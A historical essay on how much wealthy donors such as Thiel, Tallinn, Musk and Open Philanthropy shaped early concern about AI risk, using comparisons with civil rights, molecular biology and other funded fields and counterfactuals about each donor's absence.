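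A later study by Jenkins and Abigail Halcli reached a similar conclusion about many movements between 1953 and 1990. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* (Barker, 2010) quotes their finding that foundation support was "overwhelmingly reactive to indigenous protest activism", with the consumer-rights movement as the one notable exception. Jenkins and Halcli found only four grants to social movements in 1953, totalling $85,700. *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (Dobson, 2014), written for a group that campaigns for better philanthropy, describes foundations' support for the civil rights movement's leading organisations as "modest but useful".

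Barker, a critic of philanthropy, thinks donors may still have influenced when campaigns succeeded. His account of the Highlander Center, a school for activists in Tennessee, partly supports this. Foundations supplied only $4,000 of its income in 1957, but more than $73,000 the next year. In April 1960 over seventy students attended a workshop there, two weeks before the meeting that founded the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), a leading civil rights group. The students had already begun their sit-ins, so the school did not start their protest, but it gave some of them a place to meet and train.

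Comparisons of yearly totals can easily miss help of this kind, because a few large, late grants outweigh many small, early ones. In AI risk, nearly all the documented money from the four best-known donors came after *Superintelligence*, so Jenkins and Eckert's method would probably show that the money followed attention. It would give little weight to the small gifts that paid for Yudkowsky's time when AI risk was getting almost no attention.

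The later civil rights grants favoured some kinds of work over others. By 1970 grants relating to African Americans had risen from 2.5 per cent to 40 per cent of the Ford Foundation's spending on domestic programmes, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. The largest went to the National Urban League and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), both long-established organisations. Smaller donors sometimes intervened more directly. In 1960 the main American trade union federation refused to pay for a SNCC conference if Bayard Rustin, an adviser to Martin Luther King, spoke there, because it thought him too radical. SNCC dropped Rustin, and the conference organiser left in protest.

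Francis, in *The Price of Civil Rights*, describes a much more consequential case. In the early twentieth century the NAACP's main concern was lynching and mob violence. By 1925 it was badly short of money and had no prospect of large donations for that campaign. The American Fund for Public Service, known as the Garland Fund, then offered its largest donation yet, on condition that the NAACP work on education. Francis calls this "movement capture" and argues that it helped turn the NAACP towards its famous lawsuits against segregated schools. Francis categorised the subjects of board minutes from 1911 to 1940 and compared the NAACP's archive with the fund's. The minutes can show when the board's attention shifted, but the explanation for the shift depends on Francis's interpretation of letters and reports in the two archives.

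Francis thinks funders have most influence over young organisations with few other sources of money. The Singularity Institute was in that position between 2005 and 2010, when Thiel was its most important donor. It became more cautious, whereas capture by Thiel would presumably have made it keener to build AI quickly. This may be because Thiel, unlike the Garland Fund, does not seem to have tied his gifts to a subject. The competition Musk funded in 2015 is a better example of channelling, because applicants had to describe their work as making AI more robust or beneficial.

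The comparison between AI risk and civil rights is also limited. Black Americans had churches, colleges and a grievance they lived with every day, so they could organise a mass movement before foundations took much notice. Nobody had suffered from superintelligent machines, and the people who worried about them had only a few mailing lists to organise through. They probably depended more on outside money to work full-time on the subject, even though they too had the idea before funders did.

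### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

The closest scientific parallel is molecular biology, the study of life through the structure and behaviour of molecules such as proteins and DNA. In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation put Warren Weaver, a mathematician, in charge of its natural sciences programme. Weaver thought biology would advance fastest by borrowing the methods of physics and chemistry, and he used the foundation's money to encourage this. He introduced the term "molecular biology" in the foundation's 1938 annual report. Lily Kay, in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), put the programme's spending in the United States between 1932 and 1959 at about $25 million. Many of the scientists who later won Nobel Prizes for work in the field had received some of this money.

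The foundation paid for the field and named it before most biologists knew it existed, but the historian of science Pnina Abir-Am disputed the view that it had created the field. In *Social Studies of Science* in 1982, she argued that Weaver's policy mostly moved instruments and techniques from physics into biology, which strengthened physical scientists' authority over the subject, and did much less for new ideas about what life is. For example, the foundation declined to pay for an institute proposed by a Cambridge group that included the biochemist Joseph Needham, who wanted to combine biology with mathematics, physics and chemistry. Abir-Am thought historians had credited the foundation with foresight too readily because the field later succeeded.

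In 1984 the journal published several replies, along with her response. John Fuerst argued that the verdict depended on how one defined molecular biology and a funding policy. Edward Yoxen doubted that the transfer of techniques was as central to the programme as she had claimed. Robert Olby discussed Weaver's support for William Astbury, who used X-rays to study the structure of fibres, including DNA, and for the chemist Linus Pauling. Pauling is the strongest example for the foundation's defenders. He had mainly studied the structure of minerals and other simple substances, and Weaver made clear that the foundation was more interested in the chemistry of living things. Pauling began work on haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, and later worked out one of the basic structures of proteins.

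Robert Kohler, another historian, described the relationship in *Partners in Science* (1991) as a partnership. Foundation officers like Weaver visited laboratories, looked for promising people and discussed with them which projects to support. The scientists supplied the ideas and skills, while the officers could connect work in different departments and fund it for many years. Kohler's account fits the facts better than either extreme. Weaver couldn't have bought discoveries that nobody could make, but without him Pauling might have studied minerals for longer.

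Kohler's description also fits Open Philanthropy, whose staff consulted researchers about which safety problems mattered and then paid some of them to work on those problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, like Weaver's new term, gave a common name to work that scientists had thought of as separate. But Weaver's programme ran for about twenty years before the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953, and by then governments were paying for much of the research. Max Perutz, who worked out the structure of haemoglobin at Cambridge, had a Rockefeller grant from 1939 to 1945, with interruptions during the war, and in 1947 Britain's Medical Research Council set up a unit for him. AI risk research could not be expected to have come as far by 2017, two years after Musk's gift.

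### Fields that Open Philanthropy studied

Open Philanthropy did its own search for precedents. Muehlhauser (2017) wrote its report, *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, after running MIRI and joining the staff that decided how to spend Moskovitz and Tuna's money. He had a professional interest in finding that donors can build fields, but he also reported on fields that had hardly grown and warned that some of his impressions might be wrong. He read or skimmed more than fifty book-length histories but studied only bioethics in much depth.

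The table lists the fields Muehlhauser covered. The last column shows which answer from the start of this history seems to fit each field best. He does not use these labels himself.

| Field | Who paid | What happened | Closest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Several foundations, wealthy individuals, the US government | Took over much of medical ethics in the United States | Enlarged |
| Law and economics | The Volker Fund, then the Olin Foundation and others | Entered the mainstream of American law schools | Relay |
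| Neoliberalism | Businesses and their wealthy owners | Became a leading economic ideology by 1980 | Enlarged |
| Geriatrics in the US | The John A. Hartford Foundation, the Veterans Administration | Grew faster from the 1980s | Enlarged |
| Environmentalism in the US | Many small donors, some early foundation grants | Became a mass concern within a few years | Followed |
| Animal advocacy | Members and small donors | Won changes in law and business slowly | Mostly without patrons |
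| Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology | A few philanthropists | Stayed small | None, as wide recognition never came |

Muehlhauser concluded that most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as funding conferences, fellowships and professorships and issuing requests for proposals, have been tried and often work. He also found that fields varied greatly in who paid for them and how much of their growth came from outside events.

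Bioethics supports both conclusions. By his estimate, philanthropists and other funders spent $10 million to $20 million on it in the late 1960s and the 1970s. If those are dollars of the time, the sum would be worth roughly five times as much in 2017. The money founded two influential institutes, the Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, whose scholars wrote some of the field's most important texts. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84 per cent did.

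The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, argues that bioethicists succeeded because American doctors had left a gap. From 1903 to the 1970s the American Medical Association largely left ethical questions to each doctor's conscience. Doctors' organisations in Britain and the Netherlands kept their authority over medical ethics, and bioethicists there had much less influence, although both countries had the same new medical technologies. Philanthropy therefore worked best where a profession had neglected the subject. Karnofsky's explanation of the AI experts' silence is similar, since he came to believe that most of them had never examined the danger. Muehlhauser thought that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early funders, but he admitted that this was hard to know.

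Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal rules, is the best parallel for the relay in AI risk, because in both fields small early gifts supported people who later persuaded a much richer donor. Muehlhauser relied mainly on a history by the political scientist Steven Teles. The Volker Fund helped bring Aaron Director, one of the subject's founders, to the University of Chicago. Later Henry Manne, a law professor, raised money for seminars that taught economics to law professors and judges, and by 1990 about 40 per cent of federal judges had attended one. The Olin Foundation learned about the subject from Manne and became by far its largest funder. Between 1985 and 1989, Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million.

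Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology come closest to the missing test, a case in which donors kept giving while the technology did not advance. Cryonics is the freezing of the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology was the engineer Eric Drexler's plan for tiny machines that could build objects atom by atom. Philanthropists did much to keep both fields alive for decades, but neither gained acceptance in the neighbouring sciences. By the time of Muehlhauser's report, companies had frozen only about 250 people. The American government's nanotechnology programme largely excluded Drexler and supported more practical chemistry and materials science instead.

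Muehlhauser thought advocates of cryonics and nanotechnology might have hurt their own cause by seeking public attention before they had done much technical work and by criticising the scientists whose help they needed. Some of those scientists then worked to keep them out. Open Philanthropy had made a similar complaint about MIRI's communication, which suggests that AI risk could have met the same resistance. The most obvious difference is that AI improved quickly after 2010, while nobody revived a frozen body or built Drexler's machines. Muehlhauser acknowledged that doubts about whether the technology could ever work might fully explain the slow growth of cryonics and nanotechnology. If so, patrons cannot make scientists accept an unpopular idea, though they can keep work on it going.

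Environmentalism shows how quickly concern can grow without a few dominant donors. Between 1965 and 1970 the share of Americans who wanted the government to pay more attention to air and water pollution rose from 17 to 53 per cent. Foundations gave important early money to many environmental organisations, but they paid for very few of the roughly 12,000 local events on the first Earth Day in 1970. The comparison with AI risk is limited, however, because people could see and smell pollution but could not observe the loss of control over a superintelligent machine.

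### How the choice of cases distorts the lesson

Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled the field of AI risk as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, and partly because good sources existed. Both criteria favour fields that had patrons and succeeded. By 2016 AI risk was known for its donors, so similar fields would tend to have donors too. Historians also write more books about movements that changed a profession than about those that ended after a few meetings.

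Studying only the subjects that became important can make patronage look more effective than it was. Suppose patrons back 100 obscure subjects and ignore 20 others, and one in ten becomes important in each group. Ten of the twelve successes will have had patrons, although the money made no difference. To measure its effect, one would also need to know how many of the 108 failures had patrons.

Muehlhauser's study is more useful than a list of successes because it includes cryonics and nanotechnology. But those are famous failures, with books about them and supporters who are still active. He would probably never have heard of a subject that a foundation dropped after funding, say, three workshops in 1975. His conclusion that the usual methods "often work" is therefore reasonable advice about what a funder can try, but not an estimate of how often funders succeed. Open Philanthropy published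 the report in April 2017, after it had made AI risk a priority, so the cases could influence how it spent the money but not its decision to enter the field.

The debate over molecular biology has the same difficulty. Historians argue about the Rockefeller Foundation because the field succeeded, and pay less attention to foundation programmes that produced nothing memorable. Abir-Am's criticism of credit given in hindsight therefore applies beyond her own case.

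### The warnings before 2000

Concern about AI also arose without patrons. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in *Science* that people might be unable to stop a machine that acted much faster than they did, so they would need to be quite sure that it had the purpose they really wanted. I. J. Good published his account of self-improving machines in 1965. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a novelist who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards.

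These three did not need a patron to write their warnings, because they had other jobs and worked out the argument in their own time or as part of their ordinary research. None of them founded an institution to study the danger. In the four decades after Wiener's article, the subject had no dedicated research posts or grants competition. By contrast, MIRI alone had seven research fellows by the end of 2016.

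This comparison suggests that donors helped the concern grow but did not invent it. The old warnings also had a delayed influence. Yudkowsky took the idea of the Singularity from Vinge, and the leading AI textbook cited Good. Vinge's and Good's work remained available in libraries and on the internet until others had time to develop it, and donors later paid for some of that time.

But AI also mostly disappointed people during the decades without patrons. Even the computer scientists in Michie's 1972 poll who saw a substantial risk could hardly have said what to do about a machine that nobody knew how to build. Wiener died in 1964, before anyone could have asked him to run an institute, and there is little sign that Good or Vinge wanted to run one. If they never asked for money, a lack of donors cannot explain why they founded nothing.

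These three names are also a selected sample. People remember them as early prophets of AI risk partly because later writers, some of them paid by Thiel, Martin and other donors, looked for predecessors and cited them. Other people may have published similar warnings that nobody has rediscovered.

### Bias and accountability, with other funders

While Musk and Open Philanthropy were paying for work on AI risk, researchers and journalists were also becoming worried about harm from AI systems already in use. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, found that Google searches for names common among black Americans were more likely to produce advertisements suggesting an arrest record. Researchers held the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning in 2014. In May 2016 ProPublica reported on software that American courts used to predict whether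 defendants would commit further crimes. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software was almost twice as likely to label black defendants high-risk as white ones. The software's maker disputed the analysis.

Larger gifts followed in January 2017, when donors announced the $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder, promised $10 million each, and the Knight Foundation, which mainly supports journalism, promised $5 million. The money went first to centres at MIT and Harvard. The fund was larger than the $15.7 million that Musk and Open Philanthropy committed between 2015 and 2017, excluding the OpenAI grant.

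So people recognised some dangers of AI without Thiel, Tallinn, Musk or Open Philanthropy. The spread of machine learning gave journalists and academics something to investigate, and existing universities, companies and news organisations paid most of them. Fast and Horvitz found that ethical concerns about AI grew in The New York Times in the same years as worries about loss of control. Some of the growth in attention to AI risk might therefore have happened anyway, as part of a wider unease about the technology.

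The concern about bias also had donors, though it did not depend on a small number of them. ProPublica is a nonprofit that depends on donations, and the concern's funders overlapped somewhat with those of AI risk, since Hoffman had joined OpenAI's backers in 2015.

Concern about bias also had advantages that AI risk lacked. Its advocates could name people whom a system had treated unfairly, and a journalist could check the records. They could use existing discrimination law and draw on the experience of civil rights groups. In McCarthy and Zald's terms, bias had a population with its own grievance, while AI risk depended almost entirely on people persuaded by an argument about the future. That makes it more likely that donors mattered to AI risk, at least before 2014. A worry about AI that had neither identifiable victims nor donors would have left few traces, so nobody would think to use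 it as a comparison.

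## What the concern would have looked like without the money

Other fields suggest how much donors can matter, but not what would have happened to AI risk if its own donors had kept their money. Estimating that requires counterfactual reasoning, which many historians distrust. E. H. Carr called it a parlour game, as Virmajoki recalls in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals* (2024), but he also used it himself. Lebow (2000), in *What’s So Different About a Counterfactual?*, points out that when Carr wrote that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, he implied that socialism would have developed differently without Stalin. Anyone who says that Thiel launched the field of AI risk similarly implies that the field would have developed differently without him.

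### Rules for removing a donor

A counterfactual has to specify exactly what changes. Virmajoki's example is Arthur Eddington, the British astronomer whose 1919 measurement of how far the sun bends starlight helped make Einstein famous. Eddington was a Quaker who wanted to reconcile British and German scientists after the First World War. "If he had not been a Quaker" could mean that he had another religion or that he had lost his faith in humanity, and the two lead to very different histories. For AI risk, the counterfactual can be that the donors gave nothing to work on the subject, or to OpenAI as a nonprofit, but were otherwise the same people, just as rich and free to invest in companies. Musk would still warn the public about AI, and Thiel could still buy a share of DeepMind.

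A counterfactual without the money keeps whatever was already under way before the first gift. Lebow traces this rule to the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that the more historians change about the past, the less they can predict how people would have behaved in it. Even one change can alter other events, though. One counterfactual makes Richard Nixon president during the Cuban missile crisis and has him bomb the Soviet missiles. Lebow argues that Nixon would probably have sent American forces into the Bay of Pigs invasion the year before, and if that had overthrown Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in.

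Virmajoki asks whether another astronomer would have made the measurement in 1919 without Eddington. The similar question about a donor is who else would have paid, and how much later.

A long chain of events is unlikely even when each step is plausible. Lebow imagines Mozart living to 65 and founding an artistic style that restrains nationalism and so prevents the world wars. If each of five steps had an even chance, the whole story would have a 3 per cent chance. The claim that Musk's competition would not have happened without Thiel also requires about five steps. The Singularity Institute would have had to fail, Yudkowsky to stop writing, Tallinn to miss the argument elsewhere, nobody else to hold a conference like the one in Puerto Rico, and Musk to need that conference in order to give. If each step had an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all five would be 33 per cent. Lebow adds that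 the low probability of one imagined past does not make the real one inevitable.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. Lebow and the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked foreign-policy experts when a peaceful end to the missile crisis became inevitable, and also when every more violent end became impossible. The two answers should logically match, but the experts saw more room for a different outcome when they thought about the alternatives. People who imagine AI risk without its donors may overrate the donors for the same reason, so each scenario needs good arguments for and against it.

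The table gives the likeliest state of affairs at the end of 2017 with each donor missing.

| Missing donor | The idea | The research field | The press | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel | Well known, with fewer followers online | A smaller MIRI | Much the same | DeepMind starts later or smaller |
| Tallinn | Much the same | No Cambridge centre in its actual form | Slightly less coverage in 2015 | Much the same |
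| Musk | Much the same | No large open competition yet | Fewer headlines in 2015 | OpenAI smaller, later or absent |
| Open Philanthropy | Much the same | Berkeley centre probably still waiting for money | Much the same | OpenAI finds other money |
| All four | Known mainly through Bostrom, Russell and Hawking | One to three years behind | Less coverage after the peak of 2014 | Google interested, with few safety staff |

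### Without Thiel

The Singularity Institute would probably have survived without Thiel, but as something closer to one man's writing project. The Atkinses had kept it going for five years, and it had moved to the Bay Area before he gave anything. In 2007 Zahra and Cartmell together gave $198,000, more than Thiel did. But his offers to match donations gave other people a reason to donate, so without his money the institute would also have lost some of theirs. Yudkowsky would have written less if he had needed a job. Reinhart is probably right that the institute could not have provided its services without Thiel's initial support.

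The Singularity Summits would have been less likely to happen without the money. They eventually covered their costs, but someone had to pay the staff who organised them until then. Kurzweil's book had created an audience, so another group might well have held a conference on the Singularity. Its organisers would have had no particular reason to give Yudkowsky a platform, or to put two unknown founders in touch with Thiel.

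Without the donations, Thiel would still have been an investor, but Hassabis and Legg met him through the institute. They would have needed another introduction, or someone else to supply the £1.4 million he put into DeepMind. If DeepMind had started two years later, Hassabis might not have had lunch with Musk in 2012, and Musk would have had less reason to fear Google. The few hundred thousand dollars meant for a small nonprofit could therefore have done more to advance AI than to spread warnings about it.

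However, Google began its own AI laboratory in 2011 without any of these people, and Martin's school, not Thiel, paid for much of Bostrom's work on *Superintelligence*. The idea itself would have survived without the money. Most of the uncertainty is about the years from 2005 to 2010, when the institute had few donors and losing a single gift could have meant losing a post.

### Without Tallinn

Without Tallinn, two centres would each have had one fewer founder. Price took the argument seriously only after Tallinn made it to him, so the Cambridge centre would probably not have opened in the form it did. Rees had worried about human survival since at least 2003 and might have started a centre on catastrophic risks in general, with AI as a minor part. The Future of Life Institute had four other founders, and Tegmark was already writing about AI risk with Hawking, so some version of it would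 probably still have been founded.

MIRI would have lost little of its funding without Tallinn. He would have supplied only 11 per cent of its donations from 2010 to 2017 even if all the money it credits to him had arrived in those years, and the true share is probably about half that.

The Puerto Rico conference is the best evidence that Tallinn's gifts mattered a great deal. He paid for it, Musk cited the resulting letter when he gave his $10 million, and the reports from GiveWell's staff who attended settled Karnofsky's last major doubt. One modest gift thus influenced both of the largest donors. But Musk had already warned about AI on television, and Karnofsky had largely changed his mind by June 2014. Other people could also have paid for a meeting of 80. DeepMind's founders and Horvitz were on the organising committee, and Horvitz had already run a panel on the same questions through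 the AAAI. Without Tallinn, a similar meeting would probably have taken place within a year or so, perhaps with less time for superintelligence.

### Without Musk

Open Philanthropy would have been the most likely funder of a first competition. GiveWell had been investigating AI risk for a year when Musk gave his $10 million, and Open Philanthropy looked for neglected causes, so it would have had more reason to act if he had not given. But it might not have held a competition, since its large grants in 2016 and 2017 went to organisations it had chosen, such as the Berkeley centre, MIRI and OpenAI. Dewey, its first specialist on the subject, had come from running Musk's competition. Without that example, a comparable competition might not have opened before 2017, two years later than Musk's, and its winners would have produced little by the end of that year.

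The delay would have hurt some people much more than others. Grace's AI Impacts might have closed. Dietterich and Veloso would have continued their research, perhaps without describing it as AI safety. Russell would have lost a useful grant but stayed interested in the subject.

The gifts to OpenAI would have been harder to replace than the competition. Altman was already arguing in May 2015 that someone other than Google should develop advanced AI first, so the plan had another advocate, and Musk was not the only backer. But OpenAI had to recruit deep-learning researchers from companies that paid very well, and Musk's money and fame helped. If OpenAI had failed to start, its safety researchers would have worked elsewhere. Amodei, for example, could have stayed at Google, where he did most of his work on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Campos and Schiff note that Amodei and Christiano were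 at OpenAI's founding dinner, so people worried about safety were drawn to it before Open Philanthropy paid for anything there.

In this scenario, Musk would still have given his warnings and the press would still have covered them. The research field would probably have been slightly smaller, and competition among companies very different, with DeepMind facing no nonprofit rival.

### Without Open Philanthropy

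The absence of the largest of the four donors would have made the least difference by the end of 2017, because most of its money had not yet been spent. Campos and Schiff put its total giving in this field at $330 million by 2023. Its known grants up to 2017, including the one to Berkeley, come to about an eighth of that. Their statement that its importance is hard to overstate refers to the longer period.

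Russell would not have announced the Berkeley centre without substantial new money, so it would probably have waited for the National Science Foundation's decision in 2017 or for another donor. The 2015 competition would not have funded the extra projects that Open Philanthropy's money made possible. MIRI would have had to replace $500,000 in 2016, but it ended 2017 with $7.6 million in net assets, far more than it spent that year.

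OpenAI's safety work would have looked much the same. In a July 2017 podcast interview, quoted in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026), Amodei said that its safety team so far consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person joining in a few weeks. The $30 million grant might have bought influence over the team's later work, but it had not yet paid for a large team.

Any argument that Open Philanthropy mattered a great deal by 2017 has to rest on the expectations it created, because most of the money it had promised had not yet arrived. A student choosing a subject that year could see that a rich foundation had promised several years of support and that Russell's centre was hiring. Those promises probably affected some careers, but nobody has measured how many.

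### Without any of them

The loss of all four funders would have been greater than the sum of the separate losses, because fewer donors would have been left to step in. If only one had been missing, others could have made up part of the difference, as Open Philanthropy could have for Musk and small donors for Thiel. Without all four, the remaining funders would have included Martin, the Leverhulme Trust, the European Research Council, Google and several thousand small donors.

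Farquhar forecast that the field would spend $10.5 million in 2017. On his schedule, the winners of the 2015 competition would have spent about $2.2 million of it. One year of the Berkeley grant came to $1.1 million, as did half of MIRI's spending, the share that Open Philanthropy aimed to cover. Without these three sums, the field would have spent about $6.1 million, slightly less than it did in 2016. The direct loss is therefore about one year's growth, assuming that the forecast included all three sums and that nobody replaced them. The indirect loss is larger and more uncertain because it includes people who would never have met one another or found a post, so one to three years is a more sensible estimate than one.

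A world with these fortunes and arguments but no donors is also hard to imagine. The historian Robert Fogel argued that without railways Americans would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country able to make cars would have built railways too, and Lebow uses the exchange to show how a supposition can undermine itself. The technology boom that enriched the four donors also enriched McCaleb and Buterin, who both gave to MIRI without any of the four having to persuade them directly. Without the famous donors, someone else would probably have found the same essays and given money, though perhaps less.

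An optimist about this world can point to several things that the four donors did not pay for. *Superintelligence* still appears, Hawking and his colleagues still publish their article, and computers still learn to recognise images and speech. Russell still argues with his colleagues. In June 2016 Google's researchers still have practical reasons to write about accidents in machine learning, though their paper probably owes less to MIRI's ideas.

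A pessimist can answer that attention fades without jobs. Wiener's article led to no research posts in four decades. The alarm of 2014 could have faded too if readers of Bostrom's book had found nowhere to work on the problem. Bostrom also developed his ideas partly in long conversations with members of the Singularity Institute, so the book might have been weaker without Thiel and the donors he attracted.

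The optimist has the better argument about the idea and the press, because the evidence there has known dates and does not depend on the four donors. The pessimist has the better argument about the research field. Company interest is the hardest to judge. Google would have gone on building AI anyway, but the institute, DeepMind and OpenAI were so closely linked that removing one could have changed the others in ways nobody can trace.

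Lebow's last rule is to ask whether later events would have cancelled the change. He cites two historians who think that Spain could have conquered England in 1588, but that the English would soon have thrown off Spanish rule under a weaker king. For AI risk, the event most likely to have made up for the delay is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which let millions of people see what AI could do without reading an essay about it. The delay might still have mattered, since a field that is three years behind has fewer trained people when demand for their advice suddenly rises.

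### The quarrel over who made the concern

Campos and Schiff make the most careful case for a network led by donors. They describe an "elite-led project", in contrast to mass movements such as the climate or animal welfare movements, and think its shared culture and closeness to major donors help explain its rise inside leading AI companies. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, also gives the early circle a prominent place. According to a review in the Washington Free Beacon, *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, the book introduces Yudkowsky almost at once.

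The introduction of DeepMind's founders to Thiel supports this account of the companies, but the account explains public concern less well. Campos and Schiff themselves date the concern's move from a niche into the mainstream to the 2020s, after people began to use generative AI. By then the network had given its members positions and money, but it had not brought them a large audience. A product that anyone could try did that.

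A much stronger charge is that donors manufactured the concern. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and an early executive at Thiel's company PayPal, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by $1 billion. He cited a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China but only 39 per cent in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms (Roytburg 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks attributed the American figure to "propaganda money".

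Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of organisations worried about AI. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a small group including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, and concludes that the movement is "top down". Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the groups were more fragmented than this suggests. He said most people fear cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the dangers the billionaires talk about.

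The main problem with the poll, as Adelstein's reply shows, is that it measures people's overall opinion of AI. An American who has lost work to a chatbot can answer negatively without ever having heard of superintelligence. To show that donors changed minds about AI risk, Sacks would need a poll about that risk, preferably one that compared people who had encountered the donors' message with people who had not.

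Spending after 2017 may well have shaped politics in Washington, but it also cannot explain why Hawking wrote his article in 2014 or why researchers took Russell's argument seriously in 2016. By the end of 2017 Moskovitz's foundation, Tallinn and Buterin had made documented commitments of about $44 million, which is 4 per cent of the billion dollars that Weiss-Blatt estimates, and $30 million of that went to a company-like laboratory that was building AI. Weiss-Blatt's earlier review, *2023*, in Techdirt, put effective altruists' spending on AI risk at half a billion dollars since 2014. If both figures are right, donors spent about as much in the two years after that review as in the previous nine.

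Critics made a similar charge with still larger figures in 2026. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, complained of a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* also quotes a summary of a Bull Moose Project report that found a network centred on Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion, about 18 times Campos and Schiff's count of Open Philanthropy's grants for AI risk by 2023. The foundation also pays for global health and many other causes, so the larger figure may include money unrelated to AI.

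Some critics' own histories are evidence against the claim that donors "manufactured" the concern about AI. In *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) argues that accounts of effective altruism leave out its roots among people interested in AI. She notes that Yudkowsky posted about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill gave their movement that name. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* says that Open Philanthropy's decision to prioritize AI safety in 2016 "looked like a major shift in focus". If Crary is right, some of the movement's early members held the concern almost a decade before its richest foundation spent much on it. Critics can fairly say that the movement told the public too little about this, but donors in 2016 cannot have manufactured a belief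 that their advisers already held in 2007.

Defenders of the concern usually answer that the arguments came before the money. Alexander, a blogger close to the circle around Yudkowsky, makes this case against a related theory, that AI companies invented the danger to raise their share prices or keep out competitors. He writes that Amodei began discussing the destruction of humanity in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and links to a long debate from that October between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others. Amodei had also been on Karnofsky's call with Tallinn in May 2011. These conversations rule out the idea that Amodei invented the danger to sell a product, but they don't show that the concern was independent of donors, because both were about MIRI and one of the people on the 2011 call was funding it.

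Alexander's other evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning who began warning the public in 2023, although Hinton had only just left Google. This is good evidence that the concern is now sincere and widespread among researchers, but it is too recent to show how the concern would have fared in 2017 without patrons.

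Russell is the best evidence that concern about AI risk before 2017 could arise without donors' money. In 1995, five years before anyone founded an institute for Yudkowsky, he and Norvig asked what would happen if AI succeeded. But the 2009 edition of their textbook cited Yudkowsky, and *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* lists Russell in 2015 under the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had helped to found. It is unclear whether Russell was convinced before the centre was announced in November 2012, because he says only that he was convinced by 2013. He most likely came to the question on his own and sharpened his answer with help from people whom donors supported. That is enough to rule out the claim that patrons gave him the worry, but not the claim that they influenced how he expressed it.

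### How money changed what people worried about

Patronage can also affect which version of an idea becomes dominant. In *Darwin Deleted* (2013), the historian Peter Bowler imagined the nineteenth century without Charles Darwin. As Zhao explains in *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule*, Bowler concluded that scientists would still have developed theories of evolution, but that natural selection would have had a much smaller role in them. Similarly, it is plausible that without the four donors, people in 2017 would still have worried about AI, but fewer would have treated loss of control as a technical problem to solve in advance.

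The way donors chose causes encouraged this. According to *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI and its rivals, effective altruists generally used much the same test as Open Philanthropy and favoured large, solvable and neglected problems. Human extinction scores as high as possible on size. Algorithmic bias already had lawyers, journalists and civil rights groups working on it, so it scored lower on neglect however serious it was. Donors using this test would favour AI risk even if they cared a great deal about discrimination.

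Wiener and Good wrote about loss of control in the 1960s, so donors did not invent the subject. Their influence is easier to see in how people responded to the risk. Bill Joy's proposal to give up the most dangerous research would have required laws and treaties. Thiel rejected it, as Yudkowsky did for years, and Joy's side had nothing comparable to their institute. Campos and Schiff observe that campaigners against climate change and animal cruelty early on framed their causes as social problems, while philanthropy for AI risk concentrated on technical ones, such as making systems easier to understand. Technical work is easier to pay for one researcher at a time, and it does not require a donor from the technology industry to fight that industry.

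A change of patrons could also change which technical questions researchers studied. The founders' circle at MIRI and Oxford thought that alignment would be extremely hard and that AI might improve very suddenly. Campos and Schiff write that from 2015 influence moved towards Karnofsky, Amodei and Christiano, who expected gradual progress and thought the problems more manageable. That view favoured experiments on existing systems, close to the companies that built them. MIRI's mathematical work continued, but in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI eight times as much as it gave MIRI. A large donor who shared MIRI's pessimism might have built a field with more theorists and more people calling for AI development to stop.

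The donors' influence is easy to overstate. Musk's competition, the most open use of money by any of the four donors, supported research on autonomous weapons, the economy and ordinary software errors. Researchers turned towards experiments partly because, by 2015, deep learning had given them systems worth experimenting on. Bostrom and Russell might have written mainly about loss of control whoever funded them.

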